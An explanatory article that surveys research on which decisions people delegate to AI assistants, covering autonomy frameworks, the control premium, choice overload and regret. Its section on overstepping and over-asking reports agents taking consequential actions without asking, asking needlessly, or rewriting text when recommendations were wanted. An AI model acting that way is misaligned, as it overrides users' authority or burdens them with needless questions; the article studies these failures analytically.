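# Which Decisions People Want to Delegate to AI, and How an Assistant Can Tell

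## What does it mean to hand a decision to an assistant?

To delegate a decision is to let someone or something else make it. A client might tell a broker to invest savings as the broker sees fit, or a diner might ask a waiter to bring whatever is good tonight. People can now delegate decisions in the same way to AI assistants, which run on large language models and take requests in ordinary words. Some assistants, called AI agents, can also book, send and delete things, so a choice may take effect before the person has seen it. People gladly delegate some decisions and keep others, and how well the assistant would choose only partly explains which ones they keep. Psychologists and economists have studied what makes people want to choose for themselves, and what changes when a machine would choose instead. Computer scientists have worked on how an assistant could tell whether to act, recommend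 or ask for a given decision.

Delegating a decision means letting someone else make a choice, while *execution* means having them carry out a choice the person has already made. "Book me on the 10:40" is a request for execution, while "book me a flight" delegates a decision. In practice the two overlap, because execution involves small choices (aisle or window, which card to charge) and no instruction settles them all. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) call this unavoidable in *Babysitting AI Agents*, because people state tasks in short, vague sentences and so hand over considerable discretion about how to do them. *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor*, a theoretical paper on software agents, argues that incomplete instructions can be useful because they let an agent use what it knows on the spot, and that a really helpful agent must often go beyond the literal request.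 Every request therefore delegates some decisions, and the open question is which ones.

### The parts of a decision

In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could operate a web browser and other software on a virtual computer. According to New Atlas' *OpenAI's milestone autonomous AI agent doesn't just chat, it acts*, the live demonstration had the agent make plans for a wedding guest, including the hotel, the clothes and the gift. Suppose someone with such an assistant is invited to a friend's wedding abroad. Four decisions come up: whether to go, which flight to take, which gift to buy and what to write in the card.

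Each of these involves setting a goal, finding options, choosing among them, carrying out the choice and checking the result, and the same party need not do all five. For the flight, the goal might be to land by Friday evening for under 300 euros. Finding options means searching fares and discarding those that miss the goal. Choosing means settling on the 10:40, and carrying out the choice means entering the passport details and paying. Checking means confirming that the name on the ticket is right and that the airline hasn't since moved the departure.

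The guest can hand over these parts one at a time, and might well divide each decision differently. For the flight, the guest may state the goal and be happy not to see any fares. For the gift, the same guest may want ideas, pick one, and leave the ordering to the assistant. Someone who asks for ten possible opening lines for the card wants the assistant to find options but still wants to choose between them. When deciding whether to go, the guest may want the assistant only to check the calendar and estimate the cost.

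Economists divide decisions in much the same way to explain how organisations work. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) distinguish four steps: initiation (generating proposals), ratification (choosing which proposals to pursue), implementation (executing them) and monitoring (measuring decision-makers' performance and rewarding them). The same people usually handle initiation and implementation, which Fama and Jensen together call decision management. Ratification and monitoring make up decision control. They hypothesise that where managers bear little of the financial result of their decisions, the organisations that survive separate control from management. For example, a manager might propose a factory and build it once the board approves the plan, with the board monitoring the manager's performance.

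An assistant resembles such a manager. The guest is the one who sits through the eight-hour layover, so on this reasoning the assistant may search and book while the guest approves and checks. The analogy is imperfect because Fama and Jensen worry about managers whose interests differ from the owners', while an assistant may simply have misread what the guest wants. Another of their ideas seems to fit better. Some knowledge, which they call "specific information", is hard to pass on, and this is a reason to give each step to whoever already has the knowledge for it. An assistant can go through a thousand fares in seconds, but the guest has known the friend for fifteen years and could not type that into a prompt.

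People can hand over most of the work of a decision and still keep the *final say*, the authority to settle the choice. For example, a traveler might have an assistant search for flights, shortlist three, and book the one the traveler picks. This gives the traveler less control than it seems to, because the assistant has already ruled out every other flight.

### Why "how autonomous is it?" has no single answer

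If different parties can handle different parts of a decision, a single number for an assistant's autonomy leaves out most of what a person would want to know. The term "AI agent" has no standard definition either, according to *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), which treats autonomy as one of five dimensions on which systems vary, along with interaction with an environment, learning, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time. Users can be unsure of their own part in the work. In a study by Shome and colleagues, cited in the paper, some participants misunderstood when they had to take over, and some hesitated to send a prompt because they could not tell how much the agent would do.

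Engineers faced this problem earlier, with machines such as autopilots. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ranked automation on an influential ten-step scale, from a human who does everything to a computer that decides and acts alone. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. A flight assistant might gather and compare fares almost entirely by itself, leave the decision to the guest, and then pay without further help. Automation is then high for every function except deciding, and an average across the four would hide that difference. Parasuraman and colleagues also point out that automation changes what people do as well as replacing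 some of it. A guest who used to compare fares now has to judge the assistant's comparison.

| Part | For the flight | Fama and Jensen | Parasuraman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Land by Friday evening, under 300 euros | – | – |
| Finding options | Search and compare fares | Initiation | Acquiring and analysing information |
| Choosing | Settle on the 10:40 | Ratification | Deciding on an action |
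| Carrying out | Enter details and pay | Implementation | Carrying out the action |
| Checking | Confirm the name and the times | Monitoring | – |

Neither scheme includes setting the goal, perhaps because a firm and a flight crew mostly know their goals already. A personal assistant can't assume it knows the user's goal. If the guest asks about fares and the assistant takes this as proof that the guest is going, it has made the biggest of the four decisions for them.

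Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, come at autonomy from the other side and ask what role remains for the user. They define it as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without the user's involvement. That makes autonomy a choice for the developer, separate from capability: a very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has little of it. To show this they hold the model, the tools and the request constant (the request is for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI) and vary only the user's role. The five roles carry over to the wedding easily enough:

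- An *operator* plans and decides, and the agent helps on demand. The guest browses flights and asks the assistant to summarise the baggage rules.
- A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can edit its work or take over at any point. The guest hunts for a gift while the assistant looks into flights.
- A *consultant* supplies preferences and direction, but the agent does the planning and the work. The assistant asks what the couple like and goes off to find something.
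- An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants sign-off on something consequential. The assistant has picked a gift and asks whether to buy it.
- An *observer* can read a log and press an off-switch. The gift arrives at the couple's door.

The consultant and the approver both get a question about the gift, but they get quite different questions. In Feng and colleagues' example, an agent with a consultant may ask how the user wants a report formatted, while an agent with an approver has already chosen casual bullet points and asks for a yes or no. The approver has the final say but took no part in forming the choice.

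These levels describe whole agents, and Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. That may suit a regulator, but it suits the guest less well, because the guest could reasonably be an observer for the seat, an approver for the fare, a collaborator on the gift and an operator for the card, all in one afternoon. Their proposed test starts an agent on a task alone and adds user involvement round by round until the agent succeeds often enough. This measures how much involvement the agent needs, not how much the person wants. They do recognise the difference elsewhere, noting that some tasks, such as practising a language, are valuable for the person to do even when an agent could do them.

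The features of a task can't be reduced to one scale either. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists eleven, including reversibility (whether anyone can undo the effects) and subjectivity (whether success is a matter of preference). It recommends tighter limits on authority for irreversible actions, and having a human specify what counts as good for highly subjective ones. A non-refundable ticket is hard to undo, but choosing it is close to a matter of fact once the guest has stated the goal. The card is entirely a matter of preference, and it is harmless until somebody posts it. So *deference*, meaning how far an assistant leaves a choice to the person, has to vary from one decision to the next.

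### Overstepping and over-asking

An assistant *oversteps* when it makes a decision that the person wanted to make or approve, such as ordering a gift that a guest wanted to pick. It *over-asks* when it hands back a decision that the person wanted it to make, such as asking four times about seats after a guest said "anything, just get me there." Both definitions depend on what the person wants, so the same behaviour can be a fault with one guest and good service with another.

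*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) argues that an unauthorised action erodes the user's sense of control and damages trust, whatever the outcome. Mittal and colleagues cite some supporting evidence from Pochampally and colleagues, who found that users often felt regret when an agent exceeded the authority they had meant to give, even when they rated the result a success.

Both errors turn up in users' complaints. Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and used a language model to identify 6,623 reported instances of agents mishandling delegated work. "Under-escalation", which means taking a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking, accounted for 276 of them (4.2%). "Over-escalation", which means asking when the agent should have gone ahead, accounted for 81 (1.2%). In another 52 (0.8%), agents left their role, for example by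 rewriting a text when the user wanted recommendations. These counts don't show that agents overstep more often than they over-ask, because people post about what angers them. When the researchers showed 73 experienced users concrete scenarios and asked which failures they had met, the resulting ranking had essentially no correlation with the Reddit one (0.03). Under-escalation is also narrower than overstepping, since the guest may mind not having written a line in a draft card even though the line is neither consequential nor hard to reverse.

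Older work on software agents has names for such mismatches. *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor* lists "sub help" and "over help" among them. In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi use levels of delegation and help to analyse how an agent's autonomy might change with the situation. But extra help isn't necessarily overstepping. An assistant that looks up the visa rules without being told to hasn't made any decision that the guest wanted to make.

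"Over-delegating" is best avoided here because it can mean two opposite things. Tomašev and colleagues count delegation from humans to AI systems, between AI systems, and from AI systems to humans. In their usage, a guest who lets the assistant write the whole card might be over-delegating, and so might an assistant that sends the guest fourteen hotels to sort through. It is clearer to use "delegation" only when a person hands a decision to the assistant, and "over-asking" when the assistant hands too much back.

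The most visible guard against overstepping is the *approval prompt*, a request for the person's permission before the assistant takes a particular action. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) says the company trained the agent to ask permission before actions with real-world consequences, such as a purchase. A prompt before the purchase protects the guest's money, but it comes late in the decision, after the assistant has found and compared gifts and chosen one.

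### Two things an assistant may not know

To avoid both errors, an assistant has to judge which option the guest would pick and whether the guest wants to make the choice. These are separate judgments, though they are easy to confuse because asking the guest can settle either. An assistant with access to years of messages might predict with near certainty that the guest will go to the wedding, but the guest will still want to accept the invitation personally. The same assistant may have no basis for guessing which of two airport shuttles the guest would prefer, though the guest may not want to hear about it.

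Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, precisely describe uncertainty about the option and separate it from ignorance of facts. In one example, a traveller wants a later flight. Only the traveller can say what "later" means, but the agent can look up the ticket number in the airline's system, so asking for it wastes the traveller's time. They analysed 19,022 steps from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks. In 89.1% of cases the missing information was about the world, and in 10.9% it had to come from the user.

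Their method generates several guesses at what the user is after, $K$ in all, and for each guess $k$ works out a probability distribution $p_k$ over the agent's next action. Write $\bar p$ for the average of these distributions and $H$ for entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The total uncertainty then splits in two:

$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{\Big[H(\bar p) - \tfrac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k)\Big]}_{\text{about the user}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k)}_{\text{about the world}}$$

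Suppose there are two guesses about "later", that evening or the next day, and each points with certainty to a different flight. The average is an even split, with an entropy of one bit, and each guess taken alone has an entropy of zero. The whole bit is therefore uncertainty about the user. If instead both guesses leave the same two flights equally likely, because the agent hasn't checked which has seats, the whole bit is about the world. The agent asks the user when the user part exceeds a threshold. Failing that, it looks things up when the world part exceeds its own threshold, and otherwise it acts. (What a question is worth to the person, given the interruption, is a calculation of its own.)

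The formula has no term for whether the traveller wants to choose. When every guess points to the 10:40 and nothing remains to look up, both parts are zero and the agent books it. Li and colleagues include confirmation where a policy requires it, but such a policy is not evidence of what this traveller wants.

*Remembered as Brief* (2026) suggests that a system may tell users what to choose when it has information about the option but none about who should choose. In its experiment, chat models received stored notes about a user and responded to 20 scenarios in which the user faced a choice. Two judges labelled an answer "directive" if it told the user which option to take without laying out the trade-off. With neutral notes, almost no answers were directive (0 to 3%). Directive answers appeared when the notes hinted that the user liked brevity, and the effect was strongest when the notes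 contained a planted preference. Twenty scenarios is a small set, and the experiment tested answers rather than actions. A note that the guest likes practical gifts is evidence about what the guest would pick, but hardly any evidence that the guest wants somebody else to pick.

*PrefIx* (2026) is about how users want an agent to work. One user prefers it to act without confirmation, another wants to confirm related actions as a group, and another wants to confirm every action. A person can state such a preference as a *standing rule*, an instruction given in advance for a class of actions, such as "always ask before spending". That rule would cover the gift and the flight but not the card, which costs nothing to write.

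*What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* (2026) proposes, but does not test, future assistants that act, suggest, ask, wait or stay silent depending on where their uncertainty comes from. In its example, a home assistant adjusts the lights automatically once it has repeatedly observed the user's preference in the same situation, but only suggests the change in a new one. This seems fine for lighting, because few people want to be consulted about a lamp they always dim. But repeated choices are mostly evidence of which option someone prefers, not of whether they want to delegate the choice. A wedding guest who has given every couple so far a cookbook is predictable, but may still want to go to the shop and choose the next one.

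## When do people want to choose for themselves, and when would they rather not?

Economists can measure how much people value choosing for themselves. They set up experiments in which people would earn more, on average, by letting someone else decide or by relying on someone else's performance, and then see who keeps control anyway. They call the expected earnings people give up to keep control the *control premium*. Estimates range from about 8% to 32%, though researchers don't all measure it against the same thing. Yet people also let waiters, doctors and friends decide for them, and in some experiments they delegate to people who know no more about the options than they do.

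### What people pay to stay in control

Someone may refuse to delegate because they expect to choose better than the other person would, not because they value control itself. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found a way to separate the value of the right to decide from the value of the results it brings.

The experiment pairs a principal with an agent on a shared project that can succeed or fail. Whoever holds the decision right chooses a level of effort and one of two versions of the project, one better for the principal and the other better for the agent. Effort costs money but raises the chance of success. The principal starts with the decision right. She states what she will do if she keeps it and the minimum effort the agent must put in for her to hand it over. Because she doesn't yet know what effort the agent has chosen, her best plan is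 to set the minimum at the level where she would be equally happy to delegate or keep control.

The researchers now have two gambles that the principal treats as equally good: the one she faces if she keeps control, and the one she faces if she delegates at her stated minimum. Later they show her each gamble by itself, with no decision right attached, and find out what certain payment she thinks is just as good. This payment is the gamble's certainty equivalent, or CE. If she cared only about the money, the two payments would match. If she wanted something extra for giving up the right, the delegation gamble will now look better, because she no longer has to give up anything to get it. The difference is the intrinsic value of the right:

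$$v = CE(\text{delegating at the minimum}) - CE(\text{keeping control})$$

Suppose a participant has a 60% chance of winning 20 euros if she keeps control, and she will delegate only if the agent's effort gives her at least a 70% chance. When offered the same gambles without any choice about control, she values the 60% chance at 11 euros and the 70% chance at 13. The right to decide is therefore worth 2 euros to her. Her attitude to risk can't explain the difference, because it affects how she values the gambles in both parts of the experiment. Bartling and colleagues found that the large majority of their subjects valued decision rights beyond what the rights earned them. However, the method depends on people identifying the point at which they are indifferent between keeping control and delegating, which isn't easy. Someone who sets a high minimum out of a habit of bargaining would also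 appear to value control.

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, used a simpler task. Participants chose whether to bet on themselves or on a partner answering a quiz question correctly. According to their 2012 working paper, each participant previewed ten questions from her own quiz and ten from her partner's, for 15 seconds each, and estimated the chance of a right answer to each. She learned about the bets only afterwards. In each bet, she chose whether to win $20 if she later answered a certain question correctly or if her partner answered a different one correctly. Because the prize was the same, only the chances of winning should have mattered to someone who wanted the money.

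If people judged those chances accurately and wanted only to earn as much as possible, they would bet on themselves half the time. People tend to overrate themselves, and given what these participants believed, they should have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time. They actually did so 64.9% of the time. Overconfidence can account for the first 6.4 percentage points above half, but not for the other 8.5. The average participant was willing to sacrifice 8 to 15% of the expected earnings from the bets. It is doubtful that the same proportion holds for flights, but if it did, a traveller would pass up a saving of 24 to 45 euros on a 300-euro ticket to stay in control.

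In the working paper, a large enough difference in the odds also overrode this preference. When a participant's two estimates were more than 20 points apart, she almost always took the better bet. The preference appeared mainly when the estimates were within ten points of each other. In those cases, participants bet on themselves 65.8% of the time, compared with the 53.8% that their beliefs would justify. Seeing the estimates may also weaken the preference. Participants who had their own estimates on the screen bet on themselves in 59.9% of cases, compared with 64.9% in a separate group who saw only the two questions, though the difference was not quite statistically significant.

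Participants in the experiment by Owens and colleagues paid to have the result of a bet depend on their own answer. This is slightly different from wanting to choose, since they chose the bet either way. Ferreira and colleagues, in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, ran experiments in France and Japan to compare three possible motives: independence from others, power, and self-reliance. People in both countries valued control for its own sake, and self-reliance was the only significant motive in either. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* similarly proposes that a preference for authorship can explain why people keep control in various experiments. In a doctoral thesis, *On the economic value of decision rights* (2023), people who preferred self-determination put more intrinsic value on deciding, while a dislike of paternalism made no significant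 difference. If these results are right, people who hold on to a decision mostly do so because they want the outcome to be their own doing, not because they object to being bossed about.

People may also overestimate what control will do for them. Korting measured the premium in a paper on direct load control, which lets an electricity company turn down a household's appliances when demand is high. Participants valued control at 9 to 32% more than its instrumental value, meaning its value in results alone. The reasons they gave were consistent with overestimating the value of keeping their options open. At least part of the premium would then be a mistake, and the premium might shrink once people learned how rarely they used those options. The choices of Owens and colleagues' participants are harder to explain this way, because they had already stated the odds when they bet.

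### Too many options

The best-known evidence that choosing can be a burden comes from a study Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000. On two Saturdays in a California grocery store, they set up a tasting table with either 24 jams or six, and gave everyone who stopped a coupon for a dollar off. The larger display attracted 60% of passing shoppers and the smaller one 40%, but only 3% of those who stopped at the larger display bought a jar, compared with 30% at the smaller one. The paper also included experiments on chocolates and essay topics, and the effect became known as *choice overload*.

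Digital Wellbeing's *The Jam Study Strikes Back* summarises the result as shoppers being ten times more likely to buy when there were fewer jams, but that is true only of the shoppers who stopped. Of everyone who walked past, about 12% bought a jar from the small display and just under 2% from the large one, roughly a sevenfold difference. That is still so large an effect for such a small change to a shop that its size alone is a reason to ask whether it holds up elsewhere.

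Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd (2010) combined 50 published and unpublished experiments with about 5,000 participants, and found that the mean effect of offering more options on people's choices and satisfaction was virtually zero. The results varied a great deal. In some experiments a larger set put people off or left them less satisfied, and in others people did better with more to choose from. Collins (2014), in *Not the jam study again*, concluded that speakers at behavioural science conferences should retire or heavily qualify the story that shoppers bought less jam when offered more varieties.

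Even if the average effect is near zero, overload can be real under some conditions. A later meta-analysis by Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman (2015) found four that make it more likely: the options are complex to compare, for instance because none is clearly best; the task itself is hard, as it is under time pressure; people don't know what they want; or they want to choose with little effort rather than just browse. After accounting for these conditions, they found that the overall effect of a larger set was significant.

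A wedding guest with 200 hotels to choose from might be comfortable if they know that the hotel must be within walking distance of the church and cost under 100 euros, because those requirements immediately rule out most of the 200. A guest who has never visited the city, doesn't know what matters there and must book by tonight will find it much harder to choose, even from 20.

The number of options may not be the main problem, since long lists seem harder to handle when people have to justify their choice. *Is less always more?* (Jarrett, 2009) reports that Scheibehenne's team also ran its own experiments, in which 598 people chose among restaurants, charities and music downloads. The team varied several things that might cause overload, but only asking people to justify their choice clearly did so.

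In these studies, overloaded people buy nothing or like what they get less. The shoppers facing 24 jams had no one to hand the choice to, so the study doesn't show whether they would have wanted someone else to choose. Steffel and Williams (2018), in *Delegating Decisions*, tested what happens when people can delegate. In one experiment, students imagined visiting a tea shop with either six teas or 30. With no salesperson, 64% bought a tea from the small range and 37% from the large one, much as in the jam study. When a salesperson offered to help, so that students could also buy whatever the salesperson recommended, the pattern reversed: 61% bought from the small range and 86% from the large one. The purchases were imaginary and the analysis covered only 132 students, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But the reversal suggests that at least some people who walk away from a large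 selection still want the product and would be glad for someone else to pick it.

### Handing over a choice to avoid regretting it

The tea shop experiment was the last of eight in which Steffel and Williams made choices harder in different ways. In six of the eight, they directly recorded what share of people delegated. In the first two of those six, people received what they or the experimenter chose, and in the other four they imagined the situation.

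| Choice | Easier version | Harder version | Delegated when easier | Delegated when harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earphones to keep | Earbuds or large headphones | Silver or grey earbuds | 11% | 28% |
| Jelly bean to taste | 5 flavours | 25 flavours | 17% | 28% |
| Surgery for a neck injury | Plain language | Medical jargon | 20% | 38% |
| A new doctor | One doctor better on both main points | Each doctor better on one | 29% | 44% |
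| Film to rent | Fourth and tenth favourites | Fourth and fifth favourites | 44% | 66% |
| Ice cream | Two flavours far apart in appeal | Two flavours close in appeal | 32% | 42% |

In every comparison, people were more willing to delegate when the decision was harder, although the difference for jelly beans narrowly missed statistical significance. The surgery scenario is the most striking because only the wording changed between versions, while the options and their consequences stayed the same. More people left the decision to the doctor when the doctor was harder to understand, so an assistant would be unwise to read that kind of delegation as trust. The table also shows that most people kept the choice in nearly every case, including the harder ones.

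Steffel and Williams tested whether people delegate hard choices because the choices matter too little to be worth the effort. They asked 815 participants to consider choosing a new doctor. Half read that they could switch doctors freely, and half read that the choice would bind them for a year and that switching earlier would be difficult and costly. The share who delegated did not differ significantly between the groups, and people in both groups delegated more when the choice was harder. But participants rated the binding choice only slightly more important than the free one (4.93 versus 4.56 on a seven-point scale), so the result is better evidence that people delegate some fairly important decisions than that importance has no effect.

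People seem to delegate partly to get a better choice, but that isn't the only reason. In the film experiment, a friend offered to pick between two foreign films. When the friend had seen both films, 68% of participants delegated, compared with 42% when the friend had seen neither. That difference is slightly larger than the one difficulty made. But difficulty made people more likely to delegate whether or not the friend was an expert, which is what Steffel and Williams mean when they write that people delegate hard decisions regardless of the other person's expertise. When the choice was hard, 54% delegated to a friend who had seen neither film and apparently had only the descriptions to go on.

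Steffel and Williams think that such a friend can still take over some of the responsibility. In a pilot study, participants imagined disliking an ice cream that either they or Jenny, the server, had picked. On a seven-point scale, they rated their own responsibility at 5.91 if they had chosen and 4.52 if Jenny had. Even when Jenny had picked the flavour, they held themselves more responsible than her.

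The researchers then separated two feelings that a bad ice cream might cause. People feel disappointment when something turns out worse than they hoped, whoever caused it, and regret when they feel the bad result was their own fault. If people delegate to escape disappointment, they should do it most when all the flavours are unappealing, but if they delegate to escape regret, they should do it most when two flavours are close and they could easily pick the wrong one. In the fourth experiment, 823 people said how much they would prefer Jenny to choose, and then how they would feel if they chose badly themselves. People wanted to delegate more when the options were close, while unappealing options made no overall difference. People who expected more regret were also more inclined to delegate, whereas expected disappointment affected delegation only indirectly, through regret.

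This supports the regret explanation but doesn't rule out others. Participants answered the questions about regret after saying whether they wanted to delegate, so some may have been explaining a preference they had just expressed. In the statistical analysis, the path through the feeling of difficulty alone also accounted for far more of the effect than the path through both difficulty and regret. Regret is probably one reason people hand over hard choices, and something else about difficulty, perhaps the effort, seems to be another.

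The motive is clearer when the choice affects someone else. Steffel, Williams and Jaclyn Perrmann-Graham (2016) asked people to imagine booking a hotel for a business trip, either for themselves or for a boss. People were more likely to pass the choice to an office manager when the room was for the boss, especially if the options were dreary two-star hotels rather than five-star ones. According to Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’*, people in several settings were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice when it was for someone else as when it was for themselves.

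Blame accounts for part of this. In another version of the hotel experiment, participants delegated more when told that the boss would know who had made the booking than when told that the boss wouldn't. But even those whose boss wouldn't know delegated more than people booking for themselves, so the prospect of being responsible for another person's bad night was enough to increase delegation. Choosing for someone else didn't make people more inclined to postpone the decision or flip a coin, perhaps because they couldn't shift the blame to a coin.

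Participants also avoided delegating if they would remain officially responsible. They avoided handing the choice to colleagues below them regardless of who was officially responsible, because they expected to be blamed anyway. Someone who books a hotel for elderly parents may therefore get little relief from letting software choose it, since the parents will still complain to that person if the room is damp.

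### Decisions that are painful either way

Choosing the wrong ice cream or hotel causes mild regret at most. In *Tragic Choices*, Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009) studied parents whose newborn babies died after a decision to withdraw or limit life support. They analysed nine interviews from the United States and ten from France, all taken from a larger study of intensive care units for newborns. The American parents had made the decision themselves, while in France the doctors had made it and assumed the parents' consent.

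The American parents generally expressed more distress, and guilt was the clearest difference. They often blamed themselves, and one mother said, "I felt I played a part in an execution." No French parent mentioned guilt, even indirectly. One French mother said she had no decision to regret because she hadn't been the one to stop her son's life.

In the interviews, parents had mixed views about whether doctors should decide. Most of the American parents seemed satisfied to have taken part in decisions about treatment, while wishing they had been spared the one about withdrawal. One mother was angry that doctors had operated on her baby without asking her first, and also wondered how they had got her to agree to the withdrawal. French parents were divided too, and some expressed conflicting views in a single interview. One preferred the doctors to decide but thought they shouldn't be the only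 people who could say stop. Parents in both countries wanted to know what was happening, whether or not they had a decision to make.

The comparison between countries can't show by itself that choosing caused the guilt. French doctors gave parents less information about alternatives, American parents dealt with changing medical teams, and people in the two countries may differ in how much they trust doctors. Botti and colleagues therefore ran three experiments with students at Cornell University, who imagined being the parents of a premature baby called Julie. In the first, some of the 177 students had to choose whether to withdraw treatment, in which case Julie would die, or continue it, with a high risk of death or crippling neurological damage. For the others, the doctors decided to withdraw treatment. The researchers compared students who had chosen withdrawal with students whose doctors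 had chosen it, so that both groups faced the same outcome.

On a nine-point scale of negative feeling, the students who chose averaged 7.35, while those whose doctors explained both options and then decided averaged 6.61. The students who chose were also more confident that the decision was the best one, so doubt doesn't explain why they felt worse. A third group, whose doctors decided without mentioning that treatment could continue, felt about as bad as the students who chose, averaging 7.53. Having the doctors decide made students feel less bad only when the doctors had told them what the alternative was.

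In the second experiment, the doctors continued the treatment, which was the less popular option. Students who had no choice still felt better than those who chose, even when they would have decided differently from the doctors. The third experiment tested whether a sense of having caused the outcome explained the difference. Some students read that the doctors thought nothing could be done except withdraw treatment, though parents who had a choice still had to make it. Choosers felt worse than the others when students hadn't read this opinion (7.42 against 6.40), but the gap disappeared when they had (6.81 against 6.89).

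Botti and colleagues conclude that a firm medical opinion shifts some of the responsibility to the doctors. Their results only partly support this. Choosers felt better when the doctors gave an opinion, but about half of the gap closed because the students without a choice felt worse, and it isn't obvious why reduced responsibility would make people feel worse when they had little to begin with. Still, the experiment suggests an arrangement between deciding alone and not deciding at all, in which a person keeps the final say but can rely on a clear recommendation.

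The students were as ambivalent as the parents. In the first experiment, those who had to choose hated doing so but didn't want to give the choice away. They rated how much they liked having the decision at only 1.60 out of 9, and how much they would rather have had the doctors decide at just 2.74. Students whose doctors had decided were more comfortable with the arrangement but also more eager to change it. In the third experiment, they rated their wish to have decided for themselves at 6.78.

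### Does one account fit both sides?

These results seem to conflict. People give up money to rely on themselves, but they also ask a friend who hasn't seen either film to pick one. This may be because people value authority over what happens to them but dislike being responsible for painful outcomes or ones they may regret. Authority and responsibility usually come together, so whether people keep a decision depends on which matters more to them in that case.

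A rough formula makes it easier to check this account against the evidence. Let $c$ be what control is worth to someone, $g$ how much better they expect the other party to choose, and $r$ the regret or blame they expect if they choose themselves. Let $s$ be the share of that burden which delegating would remove. They keep the decision when

$$c > g + s\,r$$

The account explains these cases fairly well. In the quiz experiment, a wrong answer causes little regret, so people keep control unless their partner is clearly more likely to be right. When two ice creams are almost equally appealing, $r$ goes up because it is easy to pick the wrong one, and more people delegate. When people book a hotel for their boss, $c$ is presumably lower because they won't be sleeping there, and $r$ is higher because they could be blamed for a bad choice. If the only person they can delegate to is a junior colleague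 who can't take the responsibility, $s$ is close to zero, so they may as well choose for themselves.

This account fits the findings on importance less well. It predicts that people should expect more regret over a choice that binds them for a year, and so delegate it more often, but Steffel and Williams found no such effect. Control may also be worth more when the stakes are higher, which would offset the effect of regret, and Korting did find that the premium responds to the stakes. But a null result is a weak test of an account that can explain it by assuming two hidden effects of equal size. A simpler explanation may be that the two versions of the doctor scenario differed too little to produce an effect.

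The account also leaves out tedium. A traveller who tells an assistant to pick any seat probably wants to save the minute it takes to choose, rather than avoid regretting the choice. Effort could also explain some of the results on choice overload, since all four conditions that Chernev and colleagues identified concern how much work a choice takes or how willing people are to do it. The reason for delegating affects how to help, because a person who is tired of choosing may be happy never to hear about the decision, while a person who fears regret may want to know that someone competent made it and why.

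People may mind losing a decision less when they chose to give it up. Steffel and Williams point out that their participants could choose whether to delegate, whereas Botti and colleagues assigned people to choose or not. They suggest that this is why their participants gave decisions up, while the students in the medical scenarios resented losing them. People who hand over a choice voluntarily have still exercised some authority, unlike people whose doctor simply takes over (philosophers discuss whether delegating can itself be an exercise of autonomy). If that is right, $c$ depends on whether the person agreed to hand the decision over, so it can vary for the same decision. A guest might feel quite differently about the same hotel room if the assistant booked it unasked than if the guest had told it to.

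The formula also doesn't explain why people differ so much. In the 2012 working paper, Owens and colleagues could estimate the price that 69 participants put on control. By their more cautious method, 18 would pay to rely on themselves, six would pay to avoid it, and 45 showed no premium either way. By a less cautious method, which also counts people who never clearly gave up money for control, 45 put a positive price on it. Psychologists have treated the desire for control as a stable trait since Jerry Burger and Harris Cooper published a questionnaire for it in 1979, and people who score low on it often prefer others to make decisions for them. Patients also differ in how much say they want over treatment. An average premium of 8 to 15% is therefore a poor predictor of what any one person will want.

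Cultural differences are less clear. People in both France and Japan valued control, which is evidence against the idea that only people in individualistic Western societies do. But a 1999 experiment by Iyengar and Lepper suggests that it matters a great deal who the other party is, and that this varies with background. Children in San Francisco worked on word puzzles chosen by themselves, by an experimenter, or supposedly by their mothers. Anglo-American children kept at the puzzles longest when they had chosen them, while Asian American children did so when they believed their mothers had. The formula weighs loss of control against relief, so it doesn't cover the Asian American children, for whom a choice made by someone close was not a loss of control.

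## Which decisions do people hand to AI, in surveys and in use?

In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) asked people which tasks they would want AI to do, at a time when most AI researchers were working on which tasks it could do. They listed 100 tasks, from scheduling a meeting to diagnosing cancer, and collected about ten responses on each from crowdworkers in the United States. Each respondent rated one task for difficulty, risk and trust in the AI, and, if they would do the task themselves, for their motivation to do it. Respondents then chose one of four arrangements: no AI, a human who leads with help from AI, an AI that leads but asks for suggestions or confirmation, or an AI that decides and acts alone.

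Few people chose full automation. The most popular answer was for the human to lead, and when Lubars and Tan averaged the answers for each of the 100 tasks, no average favoured full automation. Averaging makes people look slightly more unanimous than they were, because if three people would hand over a task entirely and two want no AI, the average still doesn't favour full automation.

People were much more willing to hand over a task if they believed the AI could do it reliably (correlations of 0.52 for their own tasks and 0.59 for tasks they would ask others to do). Neither risk nor motivation had a dependable correlation with their answers, but motivation does seem to matter in one pair of tasks. On the four-point scale, reading a bedtime story to one's child averaged 1.8 and scheduling an important business meeting averaged 3. People thought the story was less risky and the AI nearly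 as capable of it, but they found it far more worth doing for its own sake (4.8 out of 5, against 2.6). Only about five people rated each task, so the pair is an illustration rather than strong evidence.

People also disagreed widely. Answers about people's own tasks scored 0.06 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is unanimity. Two of the most contentious tasks were cleaning the house and breaking up with a romantic partner.

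### Everyday life

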